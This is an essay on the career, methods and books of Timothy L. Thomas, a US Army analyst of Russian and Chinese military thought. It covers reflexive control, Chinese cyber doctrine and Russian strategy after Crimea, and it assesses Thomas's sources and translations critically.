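# Timothy L. Thomas: the career, method and books of a US Army analyst of Russian and Chinese military thought

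## From West Point to Fort Leavenworth: training as a Soviet specialist

Timothy L. Thomas is a retired US Army lieutenant colonel and an analyst of Russian and Chinese military thought. He worked for 27 years at the Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO), an Army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that uses unclassified material. He then moved to the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. According to *About Timothy Thomas*, a profile from his MITRE years, he has written nine books on Russian and Chinese military issues.

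Defense readers know Thomas mainly for those books. Most of them concern information warfare, and they draw on what Russian and Chinese officers publish for other officers. In March 2017 a House subcommittee called three witnesses on information warfare and propaganda, including Thomas to explain the Russian side. Elise Stefanik, who chaired the session, had one of his books with her. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Crafting an Information Warfare and Counter-Propaganda Strategy for the Emerging Security Environment* (2017), Thomas told the members that his office "does unclassified work" and that he was speaking for himself and not for the Army.

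According to *Mr. Timothy L. Thomas*, the U.S. Congress biography for that hearing, Thomas took a degree in engineering science at West Point and a master's in international relations at the University of Southern California. In the 82nd Airborne Division, the Army's parachute division, he commanded a company and served as a brigade S-2, the staff officer who tells the brigade commander what forces the enemy has and how it is likely to use them. The biographies give no dates for these posts and list the specialist jobs first, although company command usually comes earlier in an Army career.

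### Garmisch

Thomas specialized as a foreign area officer, an Army officer trained in the language, politics and armed forces of one region. These officers then serve in embassies, at the headquarters of the large regional commands and in operations abroad, as Brooks (2016) explains in *Reunion Visit Highlights Army FAO Program Legacy at Marshall Center*. The biographies describe Thomas's field as "Soviet/Russian studies."

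Most foreign area officers could learn about a country by living in it. Lieutenant Colonel Kelly MacDonald, who directed the program, told Edwards (2014) in *FAO Program celebrates 50 years, still relevant* that the Cold War made this impossible for the Soviet Union. The Army's substitute was a Russian school in Bavaria. The War Department opened it at Oberammergau in May 1947, and in 1964 it moved to Garmisch, where it eventually became the US Army Russian Institute. Students arrived after a first course at the Defense Language Institute and stayed two years. In the early decades most of the teachers were Russian émigrés, some of them defectors. They taught the language and the Soviet economy, geography, army and police, all in Russian.

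The institute also sent students to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Joe Clare, who graduated in 1976, told Brooks that these trips were the most impressive part of the program and did the most to make everyone work harder afterward. He said people there "actually understood what we were saying." The rest of the time, students relied on printed sources. The library at Garmisch still holds one of the region's largest collections of Russian and Soviet periodicals, and *Alumni mark 30th anniversary of attending Army Russia institute* (Tudor, 2013) describes it as a vital hub for students.

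Classes were small, with about fifteen graduates each by Edwards's figures, and some of the jobs they led to were dangerous. Major Arthur Nicholson graduated in 1982, and a Soviet sentry shot him dead in East Germany in 1985. A classroom at Garmisch is named after him.

Thomas was Director of Soviet Studies there. *Timothy Thomas*, a contributor's note in the Journal of Information Warfare, instead lists him as Department Head of Soviet Military-Political Affairs. These may be two jobs or two titles for the same job. Either way, he spent part of his Army career running the instruction of other specialists. He later taught as an adjunct professor at the Army's Eurasian Institute and lectured at the Air Force Special Operations School.

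### What an inspector could see

In his other specialist post, Thomas served as an inspector of Soviet tactical operations. The inspections came from the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the East-West negotiation that produced the Helsinki Accords of 1975. Two of his biographies instead name the "Commission" on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which is a US body that monitors human rights and other commitments.

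The Helsinki rules on military exercises were voluntary, and countries had followed them inconsistently or not at all. In September 1986 the 35 participating states agreed in Stockholm on binding ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, states had to give 42 days' notice of any maneuver involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and admit foreign observers if it involved more than 17,000 troops. A government that suspected an unannounced exercise or troop concentration could demand an inspection from the air, and the host had to supply an aircraft within 12 hours. No country had to accept more than three such inspections a year. For the first time, the Soviet Union had conceded a right to inspect conventional forces deep inside its territory.

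Thomas's inspections presumably took place between January 1, 1987, when the agreement took effect, and the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

This was a different and useful kind of experience for Thomas, who would spend the next quarter century reading. An article by a Soviet general describes how an attack should run. An inspector can count the vehicles that turn up, time a river crossing, notice whether a company commander acts alone or waits for instructions, and see where practice has drifted from the manual. Inspections also have limits. Units on a notified exercise know that foreigners are watching, and an observer still has to read the journals to learn what the General Staff expects the next war to be like.

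### The office at Fort Leavenworth

In 1985 a proposal for an office that would read published Soviet military writing was circulating in the Army and the Defense Department. Some of the staff officers who reviewed it objected that what the Soviets published on tactics and strategy was simply disinformation. Turbiville, Prinslow and Waller (1999) recall the dispute in *Assessing Emerging Threats Through Open Sources* and give the argument that eventually won. Even if a military is determined to keep secrets and mislead foreigners, its officers still have to exchange ideas, and in an organization that large they do much of it in print.

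This is the basic case for open-source analysis, intelligence research that uses only published material such as journals, speeches and books. It depends on a reader who knows the language and the region and has enough military competence to follow a technical dispute, because in Soviet texts a slight change in an item's wording or placement could carry meaning. The reader also has to allow for deception, as Turbiville and colleagues caution in a footnote. Alan Tompkins, who developed training in open-source methods, compared published material to the outer pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, which supply the frame, while some of the missing inner pieces may exist only in classified reporting. The article by Turbiville and colleagues, which appeared while he was FMSO's director, cites the office's successes in general terms but doesn't describe a particular judgment that later evidence confirmed.

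General William Richardson, who headed the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, set up the office at Leavenworth in 1986 as the Soviet Army Studies Office. Its model was the Soviet Studies Research Centre, which had been at Sandhurst, the British Army's officer academy, since the 1970s. Bruce Menning was the office's first director, and Colonel David Glantz, well known for his histories of the Soviet army in the Second World War, was the second. Much of the early work concerned Soviet operational art, the planning of campaigns at a level between single battles and the strategy of a whole war.

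The staff were academics, foreign area officers and other analysts whose job was to learn about the Soviet Army primarily from its own writings. Their work was unclassified, so instructors could use it in classrooms and units could use it in briefings. The Foreign Military Studies Office's *About FMSO* sums up the subject matter as what "they think they think," which also fairly describes what Thomas went on to study. Studying this guards against mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a foreign military thinks in one's own concepts.

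Within five years the Soviet army, for which the office was named, no longer existed. Military Review (1991), the Army's professional journal, devoted its December issue to the change. In it, Lieutenant General Wilson Shoffner, whose command included the office, explained that it had become the Foreign Military Studies Office and now had three parts. One still studied the Soviet Union and its successor states, another studied European security, and the third studied what the Army then called transnational issues, such as terrorism and the drug trade. The issue's articles range from the Yugoslav army to the US-Colombia extradition treaty.

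FMSO's range kept growing. From 1997 it trained and managed military reservists who built a database of published material on foreign countries, starting with Africa. By 1999 more than a hundred reservists were taking part, and there was a China team. The subjects Thomas lists in his congressional biography look a good deal like the office's, and include peacekeeping, psychological operations and low-intensity conflict as well as information war.

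### When he arrived

Thomas started at FMSO between early 1990 and early 1992, give or take some months for rounding, while he was still in the Army. This range comes from counting back 27 years from March 2017, when he testified while still at FMSO, and from January 2019, by which time he was at MITRE. He left the Army in the summer of 1993, and if he had joined FMSO as a civilian then, 27 years would have run to 2020.

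The December 1991 issue of Military Review supports an early arrival at FMSO. Its table of contents lists an article on the Czechoslovak armed forces and public trust by "Lieutenant Colonel Timothy L. Thomas, US Army," and Shoffner wrote that the issue reflected the interests of FMSO's researchers. Contributors did not have to belong to the office, so the early arrival remains an inference, though it best fits the dates. The article also shows that Thomas was writing on Eastern Europe at the time, whatever his specialty was called.

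### *Military Thought*

The most important publication such an office reads is *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl'*), the main theoretical journal of the Russian defense ministry. It began in 1918 under another title and took its present one in 1937, according to the Max Planck Digital Library, and it answers directly to the General Staff. From 1947 to 1989 its cover restricted it to "Generals, Admirals, and Officers Only," according to *Microform*, a catalogue entry from the Liddell Hart Centre for Military Archives. The Leavenworth office therefore had no open access to current issues for its first three years. If the dates above are right, Thomas arrived shortly after the restriction ended.

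In 1960 the journal's editors started an additional, top-secret series for officers at the level of army commander and above. The preface to the first issue shows most clearly why officers argue in such a journal. A Soviet official passed it to American intelligence, and the CIA (1961) circulated a translation. The editors complained that Soviet theory still relied on the experience of the last war, although missiles and nuclear weapons had changed the next one. They wanted senior commanders to attack outdated views in "sharp, controversial, and forcefully argued" articles, as in a conference held by correspondence. Every issue carried a notice that articles expressed only their authors' opinions.

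Several titles in those first issues concern the "initial period" of a war, the opening phase that many Russian theorists expect to be decisive. Russian military writers used the same phrase half a century later, which is one reason analysts like Thomas pay attention to vocabulary.

The preface is evidence both for and against relying on open sources. It shows that the debate was real, since an argument staged for foreigners would not appear in a top-secret publication. But the editors created the series because responsible officers would find it difficult to speak so freely in other publications. Some of what mattered most was missing from the less restricted versions, and a reader of today's public journal has to assume that something similar may be true now.

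Even so, contributors to the public journal disagree openly. For *Vision Impossible?*, Eklund (2015) read its issues from 2008 to 2015 and found more than twenty articles disputing what Russian military science is for. Some contributors thought the field was in crisis. Major General I. N. Vorobyev and Colonel V. A. Kiselyev argued that it focused too much on past wars and lagged behind the United States and NATO in absorbing new technology and ideas. Lieutenant Colonel S. V. Fomov saw its refusal to follow intellectual fashion as its great strength. Three other contributors accused the "top managers" of the military reform of ignoring new ways to judge the quality of research. Eklund chose the examples himself and used only this journal, so they illustrate the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

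He suggests that the reform then under way fueled the quarrel. Officers stood to gain or lose from it, and other officers would read their arguments in the journal. Eklund notes that they rarely or never publicly debated the direct control that the ministry and the General Staff hold over military research.

*Military Thought* also publishes official texts. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Chief of Russia's General Staff Academy Speaks Out* (1993) reported that in May 1992 the journal printed the draft of Russia's first post-Soviet military doctrine, which gave priority to preparing for wars with existing and emerging conventional weapons. An American reader could therefore find a colonel's proposal and a state-backed draft in the same journal, and judging how much weight each carried was now a large part of Thomas's job.

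## Information warfare and the China books, 1993 to 2013

When Thomas left the Army in 1993, Russian officers were starting to write about information as a weapon, and he began to study the subject too. The notes to one of his later articles, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004), cite some of this literature. In February 1994 the army newspaper *Red Star* published "Information is also a weapon," by a major general and a colonel. Two years later Major General N. I. Turko, an instructor at the General Staff Academy, argued at a Moscow conference that an opponent's skill in information war was more dangerous than his direct use of arms. Turko believed that American information weapons had done more than any others to bring down the Soviet Union.

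Jacob Kipp, Thomas's director, wrote in the foreword to *Cyber Silhouettes* that by 2005 Thomas had been studying foreign information operations, the American term for such activity, for nearly ten years (Thomas, 2005). In a 2009 talk, Thomas compared his work on cyber warfare to his earlier job monitoring Russian intelligence at the Soviet Army Studies Office during the Cold War, according to The Dartmouth's *Analyst discusses cyber warfare* (2009). The office had dropped that name by the end of 1991, so the remark is further evidence that he arrived there early.

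### Systems and minds

Russian writers divide information warfare into information-technical effects, which act on systems, and information-psychological effects, which act on minds. Thomas used this division to organize a chapter of *Cyber Silhouettes* on Russia's second war in Chechnya, which began in 1999. The technical part covers drones, electronic warfare and the reconnaissance-strike system, which passes targets from sensors to weapons. The psychological part covers the news media and the war's effect on soldiers. The internet has a separate section. It fits both categories, since a website is a system that an enemy can attack and also a way to reach the enemy's own public.

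In an article that a French website posted in March 2000 as *La perception russe des opérations d'information*, Thomas acknowledged that the Russian and American approaches had much in common. Specialists in both countries studied foreign electronic warfare and command systems and used information for psychological operations. But his English title contrasted "dialectical" with "empirical" thinking. Dialectical reasoning, which Soviet officers took from Marxism, works through the clash of opposites, so a Russian theorist considering a new weapon soon asks what countermeasure it will provoke.

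Thomas thought the United States neglected the psychological half of information warfare. He made the case in *The Mind Has No Firewall* (Thomas, 1998), published in the Army War College's journal, *Parameters*. He argued that people also process data, through the eye, the inner ear and the brain, and that the wrong signal can disable them. Strobe lights can cause epileptic seizures, and pulsating lights in a television cartoon had recently made children in Japan ill. American doctrine defined the ultimate target of information warfare as any process that depends on information, "whether human or automated", so the soldier at the screen was as much a target as the computer. Yet Thomas found no mention of protecting the operators in any account of a large 1997 demonstration of new command systems.

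Thomas's argument is sound so far, but much of his evidence for the threat is poor. He gives a lot of space to Russian claims about "psychotronic" weapons, which supposedly control or damage the mind from a distance. He repeats Major I. Chernishev's list, which includes a generator that sends harmful radiation through telephone lines and research into moving objects by thought. He also reports Moscow researcher Victor Solntsev's claim that a computer virus could put operators into a trance by showing them a color pattern in every 25th frame. There is no good evidence for the virus or telekinesis.

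Thomas concedes that many American scientists would question the research, but he writes that his point is that people in Russia believe in it. That would be a legitimate finding for an office that studies what "they think they think." But he also says in his own voice that the means to alter the body's data processing "already exist," and cites as confirmation an article on the website of *Nexus*, a magazine that favors conspiracy theories. One of his notes concerns a Russian article compiled from the foreign and Russian press, in which he could not tell where a particular claim came from. An analyst who works from open sources can easily pick up a rumor in Russian that started in America.

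Thomas made his better point without relying on psychotronics in *Is The IW Paradigm Outdated?*, an article for the Journal of Information Warfare. He argued that technology was joining the data processing of machines with that of minds, and that the Pentagon might need "Mind-Machine" concepts to deal with this.

### Reflexive control

Reflexive control is the Soviet and Russian theory of feeding an opponent information that leads him to choose what you want. Vladimir Lefebvre, who later moved to the West, developed it in the Soviet Union from the study of games in which each player models the other. He defined it as a process in which one adversary passes the reasons for making a decision to another. The opponent must reach that decision himself, without learning that someone else wanted it.

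Soviet officers were slow to accept the idea. When Major General M. D. Ionov began writing about it in the 1970s, no Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term, so he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. American analysts were describing the theory by the mid-1980s, and Thomas credits Clifford Reid with a thorough account from 1987. Thomas added the Russian military writing of the 1990s and what people had told him in Moscow.

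Colonel S. Leonenko explained the mechanism. A commander judges incoming reports through a "filter" of concepts, knowledge and experience, which helps him to separate true information from false and useful from useless. The other side studies this filter, looks for its weak point and sends him something that will get through. Leonenko also graded opponents by how deeply they model each other:

- If side A acts without considering side B at all, A's degree of reflex is 0.
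- If A predicts B's behavior but assumes that B is not predicting A's, the degree is 1.
- If B has also reached the first degree and A allows for it, A's degree is 2, and so on.

The side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning.

Ionov listed four ways of influencing the enemy's choice. A commander can apply pressure, for example with an ultimatum or a show of force. He can present a false picture, perhaps by appearing weak where he is strong. He can attack without warning, which leaves the enemy little time to think. Or he can influence how the enemy makes decisions, for example by publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine. This last method bears directly on Thomas's own work, since a distorted doctrine would be meant to fool analysts like him who read foreign doctrine.

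Thomas's clearest military example is a Soviet deception from the Cold War. The Soviet military paraded fake intercontinental missiles with warheads that looked huge, suggesting that each missile carried more than one. The planners knew that foreign attachés attended regularly and reported what they saw in detail, because parades were one of the few places where they could legally collect military information. The planners wanted Western governments to believe that Soviet missiles were far more formidable than they were, and they prepared further false evidence for intelligence services to find when they checked. They hoped Western scientists would waste time and money trying to copy the technology.

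Thomas took the story from a 1999 article in the newspaper *Moskovskii komsomolets*, and he offers no evidence that any Western laboratory was deceived. The plan also relied on predicting how a government would respond to a false belief, which is much harder than creating the belief. A government that believed in the missiles might just as well have built more of its own, which would have hurt the Soviet Union.

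The Russian theorists saw other ways the method could fail. Ionov warned that the enemy may discover the attempt and begin his own, and that better reconnaissance makes discovery more likely. Leonenko thought that computers could make deception harder, because they process data fast enough to expose it, but also easier, because they lack the intuition that might make a person suspicious.

Captain First Rank F. Chausov, a naval officer, tried to quantify the risk. He defined it as the difference between guaranteed effectiveness (*E*<sub>g</sub>), the least a force will achieve whatever the enemy does, and situational effectiveness (*E*<sub>s</sub>), what it achieves through the commander's chosen action. Suppose a plan would destroy 30 percent of an enemy force in the worst case and 70 percent if the deception works. The risk is the 40-point difference, which depends on the commander judging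 the enemy's thinking correctly.

Another difficulty is that almost any bad decision can look like reflexive control afterward. Some Russians considered the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program of the 1980s, a classic case because it drew the Soviet Union into spending it could not afford. Thomas also cites a Russian colonel's view that someone had staged the 1995 bombing of a Sarajevo market to mislead decision-makers, but in 2007 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that Bosnian Serb forces had fired the mortar round.

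He tells a more elaborate story about October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. In it, the police let protesters overrun one of their communications posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation between two officers about storming the building, in which one ordered the other to kill "the Chechen," meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes Khasbulatov and Alexander Rutskoi, the former vice president, appeared on a balcony and told the crowd to capture the television station instead, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. Thomas heard this in Moscow in 1994 from a lieutenant in the interior ministry. It may be true, but he gives no second source, and the ministry had an obvious interest in claiming that the day's violence resulted from a clever plan.

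### The three books on China

By 2000 Thomas was applying the same approach to China. *Like Adding Wings to the Tiger* (Thomas, 2000) surveyed five years of Chinese articles and books on information war. His first conclusion was that Chinese writers felt a compelling need for their own theory, one that suited Chinese culture and the country's economic and military circumstances.

*Dragon Bytes* (Thomas, 2004), a 168-page book, has nearly the same subtitle as this article and extends the survey to 2003. Thomas's later books give 1999 as its starting point, but its own subtitle gives 1995. The book's most distinctive subject is the stratagem, a traditional ruse for misleading an opponent, which Chinese writers were adapting to computer networks. For example, a modern commander would send misleading packets of data, much as an ancient general might have lit extra campfires. Thomas considered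 the chapter on stratagems important enough to reprint in his next book.

That book was *Decoding the Virtual Dragon* (Thomas, 2007). Its sources are seven Chinese books and one journal article, and several of their authors and editors had held senior posts in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Richard Bejtlich, a network security specialist, says in TaoSecurity's *Review of Decoding the Virtual Dragon Posted* (2010) that the book covers 2004 to early 2007. Thomas gives the period as 2003 to 2006, and the eight works date from 2001 to 2005.

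Thomas's main finding was that Chinese officers reason about strategy differently from Americans. American strategists tend to ask what ends they want and what ways and means will achieve them. The Chinese treat strategy as a science, with basic and applied theory and an academy to develop it, and they distinguish its objective side from its subjective side. Thomas argued that, as a result, they use the same technology differently from Americans.

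His most striking example came from Dai Qingmin, a retired major general who had run the General Staff's information warfare directorate. "Computer network reconnaissance is the prerequisite for seizing victory in warfare," Dai wrote, and he wanted much of it done in peacetime. A force that waits until war begins will not know which enemy systems matter or how to get into them. Bejtlich quotes another passage to the effect that network warfare no longer has separate states of peace and war.

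Thomas used such passages to explain events. American investigators had recently traced a series of intrusions into Defense Department computers, code-named Titan Rain, to China. Another general, Xu Xiaoyan, had urged the PLA to theorize less and do more in practice, and Thomas suggested that "perhaps this is why" such intrusions were becoming popular. This is a guess, because an article can show that an idea was respectable among senior officers, but linking it to a particular intrusion takes technical or secret evidence. Thomas had been more careful at the start of the same introduction, where he wrote that the exact number of Chinese operations and their actual intent were unknown.

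*The Dragon's Quantum Leap* (Thomas, 2009) draws on a wider range of material, including *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two PLA colonels that had alarmed Western analysts; sixty-six articles on military culture from the journal *China Military Science*; and the views of Taiwanese specialists. Thomas concluded that the PLA was changing from a mechanized force to an "informatized" one, which organizes its weapons and command around information technology, and that its officers were deliberately cultivating a new way of thinking to match. They had seen what American technology could do in the wars in Iraq and Kosovo.

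One consequence was an interest in striking first. Major Peng Hongqi argued that the weaker side in information war has to take the offensive, especially in peacetime, when it can collect information and build up its technology. Thomas thought Peng was claiming something close to a right to attack a stronger opponent first, as Bejtlich reports in TaoSecurity's *Review of The Dragon's Quantum Leap Posted* (2010). Chinese theorists openly described a first strike as the only way to offset an opponent's superiority in information, and Thomas found this worrying if they really believed it.

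### Two more books, on China and Russia

*Three Faces of the Cyber Dragon* (Thomas, 2012) updated the China series. The three faces are the spy, the attacker and the peace activist, who promotes China's image and its peaceful intentions. Thomas linked the spy and the attacker more firmly than before, arguing that intruders who plant code or find weaknesses in peacetime allow China to "win victory before the first battle." This reading has held up well. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had positioned themselves inside US energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis.

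Thomas also wrote in the book that the Russians still tended to keep the technical and psychological sides of information warfare apart, while the Chinese combined network attack with electronic warfare and wanted to link all their forces into a "system of systems."

His main book on Russia from these years is *Recasting the Red Star* (2011), published by the Foreign Military Studies Office. Thomas covers the military reform that began under President Dmitry Medvedev, the Soviet and imperial traditions behind it, and the war with Georgia in August 2008. He also includes chapters on deception and information warfare, but in this book they are part of a wider account of how Russian officers expected to fight.

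### Whose translations

Thomas does not speak Chinese, as he states in *Cyber Silhouettes*, *Decoding the Virtual Dragon* and *The Dragon's Quantum Leap*, though admirers often say that he reads both Russian and Chinese journals in the original. He relied on the Open Source Center, the government service that monitors and translates foreign publications, and on individual translators. Bart Zobel, a senior chief in the Navy Reserve, translated two of the books Thomas used for *Decoding the Virtual Dragon* from cover to cover, nearly half of a third and parts of a fourth. For *The Science of Military Strategy*, Thomas used an English version that the Chinese had produced. Bejtlich correctly credits American translators and the Open Source Center when he describes the China books.

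The misunderstanding may come partly from the foreword to *The Dragon's Quantum Leap*, in which FMSO's director wrote that Thomas used mainly "original Chinese source material." The director presumably meant works by Chinese authors rather than Western commentary on them.

Thomas had, however, studied Russian at the Defense Language Institute and at Garmisch. In 2005 he mentioned "his own Russian translations" alongside those of Robert Love, FMSO's official translator, and of the government service. But he worked from English more often than his reputation suggests. In the 2004 article he cites the English edition of *Military Thought* for Ionov and Komov, and thanks Love for help with Chausov. For *Recasting the Red Star* he used only translations, first from the Open Source Center and after August 2009 from contractors, with some by Love. He was still using translations at MITRE, where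 he thanked Harold Orenstein in a 2019 report for translating key Russian documents. He could check an odd passage against the original if it was in Russian, but had to ask someone if it was in Chinese.

An analyst who relies on translations loses some control over what he sees. A monitoring service picks articles that it expects its customers to want, so an argument that nobody in Washington has noticed may go untranslated. Thomas reduced this problem by having entire books translated, but he still had to choose them without being able to browse.

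Translation also blurs terms. Thomas's translators rendered one Chinese word in several ways, including "informationization" and "informationalization," before he settled on "informatization" for his own text. Several Chinese linguists told him that "Beyond Limits Warfare" would be a closer title for *Unrestricted Warfare*, since the published title sounds more lawless in English. The 2004 article cites a list of methods by Colonel S. A. Komov from the English edition of *Military Thought*. "Overload" appears twice in the list, once for sending the enemy conflicting information and once for sending him too many messages. A reader of the English cannot tell whether Komov used two different Russian words.

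Other things survive translation, such as who wrote a text, what post he held, when he published it and how his argument runs. An American officer can see the importance of Dai's sentence about reconnaissance without knowing Chinese, and he would probably never have read it without a translator. Thomas noticed that bookshops in China stocked thirty or forty American military books in translation, while a military bookshop in the United States usually had about five Chinese titles. His reliance on translators matters most when a conclusion depends on a single word. For example, one of his Chinese sources equates "informatized war" with the American term "network-centric warfare," and only someone who reads Chinese can judge how much of the original meaning the American term leaves out.

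## Explaining Russia after Crimea, 2014 to 2017

At the end of February 2014, days after protests in Kyiv drove President Viktor Yanukovych from office, Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula in March and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine that spring. American officers who had paid little attention to Russian military journals now wanted to know whether the operation had followed a published plan.

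Thomas's first long explanation of Russia after Crimea was a 441-page book, *Russia Military Strategy* (Thomas, 2015). It covers President Vladimir Putin's personality and how Russia makes strategy, then new weapons such as drones and robots, and finally the Arctic and the reasons for the operations in Ukraine. The first part also describes the steps Russian officers follow to evaluate a military situation. Thomas described these steps more briefly in a spring 2016 monograph, *Thinking Like a Russian Officer* (Thomas, 2016), which is the clearest example of how he worked.

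### Forty-five articles

For the monograph, Thomas considered 45 articles from 2003 to early 2016, most of them from *Military Thought*. He sorted the authors into four groups by office, experience and influence.

| Group | Authors | Articles on his list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makhmut Gareev, Valery Gerasimov, Andrey Kartapolov | 10 |
| 2 | S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov | 9 |
| 3 | I. N. Vorobyev and V. A. Kiselyov | 15 |
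| 4 | Everyone else, including some civilians | 11 |

Gareev, a veteran of the Second World War, was president of the Academy of Military Science. Gerasimov was chief of the General Staff, and Kartapolov had run its Main Operations Directorate. Chekinov, a colonel, and Bogdanov, a lieutenant general, had both left active service and wrote about strategy and future war. Vorobyev and Kiselyov wrote mostly about tactics and operations.

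The groups help with the old problem of judging how much weight to give an article. When Gerasimov asks for research on a subject, institutes under the General Staff can be expected to do it, while a retired officer can only hope that someone will take up his idea. Thomas also looked at where the editors of *Military Thought* had placed an article, since several on his list were printed first in their issues.

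Thomas took his definitions from Russian texts and dated each use of a term. For "correlation of forces," he cites articles from 1968 and 1969, a dictionary from 1983 and a speech that Gerasimov published in 2014. This shows that the vocabulary lasted, though officers can keep an old term while changing the practice it describes.

### From forecast to decision

The process that Thomas reconstructed begins with forecasting. Yu. V. Chuyev and Yu. B. Mikhaylov, in a Soviet book of 1975, distinguished a forecast, which is what may occur, from a plan, which is what is supposed to occur. Their military-strategic forecasting deals with the character of a future war and with each side's aims and forces. Its results feed into military-economic forecasting, which estimates the effect of a war on the economy. Military-technical forecasting deals with weapons. (Thomas leaves out a fourth kind, operational-tactical.)

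A short-term forecast covers five years and should be precise, while one that reaches beyond ten years gives only general directions. Chekinov and Bogdanov expressed the loss of accuracy as a rule, in which precision *P* falls with the square of the time *t*:

*P* ∝ 1/*t*²

Putin wanted military analysts to look 30 to 50 years ahead. Under the rule Thomas gives, a 30-year forecast would be 36 times less precise than a five-year one. He gives no unit for precision, so the rule serves more as a warning about long-range forecasts than as a way to calculate their precision.

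Next, officers compare the two sides' strengths, or the correlation of forces and means. The 1983 dictionary calls this an objective indicator of combat power, which staffs calculate from the number and quality of units and weapons. For example, S. V. Kuralenko wrote in 2012 that an attacker's air force needs to be four to eight times stronger than the defense. But Soviet writers also included factors that nobody can count, so two competent staffs could start from the same facts and get different answers. The 1968 article added political and psychological factors, and in 1969 S. Tyushkevich gave the decisive role in battle to the commander's skill.

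The third step is to choose forms and methods. Gerasimov used the phrase eleven times in a 2013 speech, and Thomas complained that hardly anyone in the West had commented on it. In brief, Thomas defines a form as an organization, and methods as the weapons and military art it uses. But his sources seem to use "form" for the way a force organizes its action, not for the organization itself. The dictionary's forms include operations, engagements and strikes, and a 2008 article in *Military Thought* describes form as the organizational side of troop actions. Thomas stretched the term further in 2017, when he told Congress that the forms of information warfare could include the television network RT.

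Finally, Russia's leaders decide whether to begin the initial period of war. Chekinov and Bogdanov defined this in 2012 as operations by forces that a country has deployed before the war starts. These forces either achieve the first strategic objectives or create good conditions for the main force. They thought this period might last four to six weeks and could decide the war if the attacker seized or destroyed the enemy's control centers. If the comparison of forces doesn't favor war, the leaders can use nonmilitary or indirect measures instead and keep reassessing.

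### The template and Crimea

Thomas applied these steps to Crimea. Russia had agents in Kyiv, and insiders in the presidential administration and the defense ministry, who could report that nobody was in charge. Its Black Sea Fleet already had a base on the peninsula. Moscow sent in soldiers cautiously, then sent more when Kyiv did not respond. Thomas suggests that Russian planners had also assessed the United States and found its forces tired, mostly outside the region and short of money.

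He thought the same process had led to different choices elsewhere. Russia used only cyberattacks against Estonia, combined them with open force in Georgia, and relied on local fighters in eastern Ukraine, joined by Russian soldiers who were supposedly "on vacation".

This is a plausible account of Crimea, but Thomas wrote it two years later and cites no Russian planning document. He says only that Russia "may have" made such an assessment of the United States. The template would also have fitted the opposite outcome, because if Russia had stayed out, an analyst could have said the correlation of forces was unfavorable. A real test would be to apply the steps before a crisis and predict the outcome, which Thomas did not do in the monograph.

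Thomas did notice one mismatch between Russian theory and practice. Russian theorists insist that a country needs information superiority before it starts a war, but he thought Russia's military sometimes took risks without it.

The template is more useful as a guide to what to watch. For example, Thomas noted that Russia had added three divisions to its Western Military District and put Kartapolov in command there. He saw this as a dramatic change in the correlation of forces, and an analyst could track it without knowing what Moscow intended.

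### New-generation or new-type war?

Many Western analysts were using a different framework, "new-generation war." Chekinov and Bogdanov had described it in *Military Thought* in October 2013, four months before Russia moved into Crimea. They expected an attacker to begin months ahead with propaganda and other psychological measures. Large-scale reconnaissance and subversion would come next, then several days of attacks from air and space. Ground troops would finish off whatever was left. Janis Berzins, of Latvia's National Defence Academy, used the term to explain what Russia had just done in Ukraine, and Thomas credits Berzins's "excellent paper" with making the term popular.

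The early stages in the article resemble Crimea, but the next stage is an air campaign, and Russia took the peninsula without one. The article also forecasts the use of "psychotronic" effects and of unspecified means to cause earthquakes and typhoons. Reading it as the plan for Crimea requires ignoring much of it.

Thomas objected that Russian officers had stopped using the term. Gerasimov had not used it in his speeches. In early 2015 Kartapolov gave a speech on "new-type war," with a diagram showing how such a war might unfold. That October, Chekinov and Bogdanov used Kartapolov's term in an article on forecasting. Thomas thought they were probably matching their wording to an official source.

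He was less consistent about how completely "new-type war" had replaced "new-generation warfare". In the monograph he wrote that nobody had used "new-type war" since Kartapolov, although he had already quoted Chekinov and Bogdanov using it three times. In *The Evolution of Russian Military Thought* (October 2016), he judged that the new term appeared to have "won out" but that the old one might still be relevant. By the summer of 2017 he was writing that "new-generation warfare" had not appeared in Russian military publications since 2013.

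Later evidence about Chekinov and Bogdanov supports him. Thomas (2021), in *Russia's New Way of War 2020: Chekinov, Bogdanov*, reports that one of their works uses the term "new-type war" twelve times but never "new-generation war". They have published nothing since 2017, and nobody has explained why.

Thomas did not persuade his own employer. FMSO belonged to the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which kept the older label, "new generation warfare", for a major study, as shown in *Unclassified Summary of the TRADOC Russian New Generation Warfare (RNGW) Study* by Jones, Waddell and colleagues. This probably did little harm. Thomas noticed that several trends in the 2013 article match Gerasimov's speech of that year almost word for word, so a reader would have learned much the same under either label. The distinction matters more for deciding who speaks for the General Staff, because Western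 readers were treating a forecast by two officers outside the active force as policy.

### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

Gerasimov gave a speech to the Academy of Military Science in early 2013, and a version appeared that February in the newspaper *Military-Industrial Courier*. He said that countries no longer declare wars and that nonmilitary methods are sometimes more effective than military ones. After Crimea, many Western writers took this for a blueprint and called it the "Gerasimov doctrine," a name that the British analyst Mark Galeotti had coined on his blog and later publicly regretted.

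In early 2016 Charles Bartles, Thomas's colleague at FMSO, objected in *Getting Gerasimov Right* that Gerasimov was describing the world as he saw it, not proposing a Russian way of war. Gerasimov had published his article before the protests in Kyiv began, so he could not have foreseen what followed from them. Bartles suspected that the article was partly a bid for money from the political leaders who divided funds between the military and the security services. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a research institute in Washington, likewise called the article a request for study of how warfare was changing.

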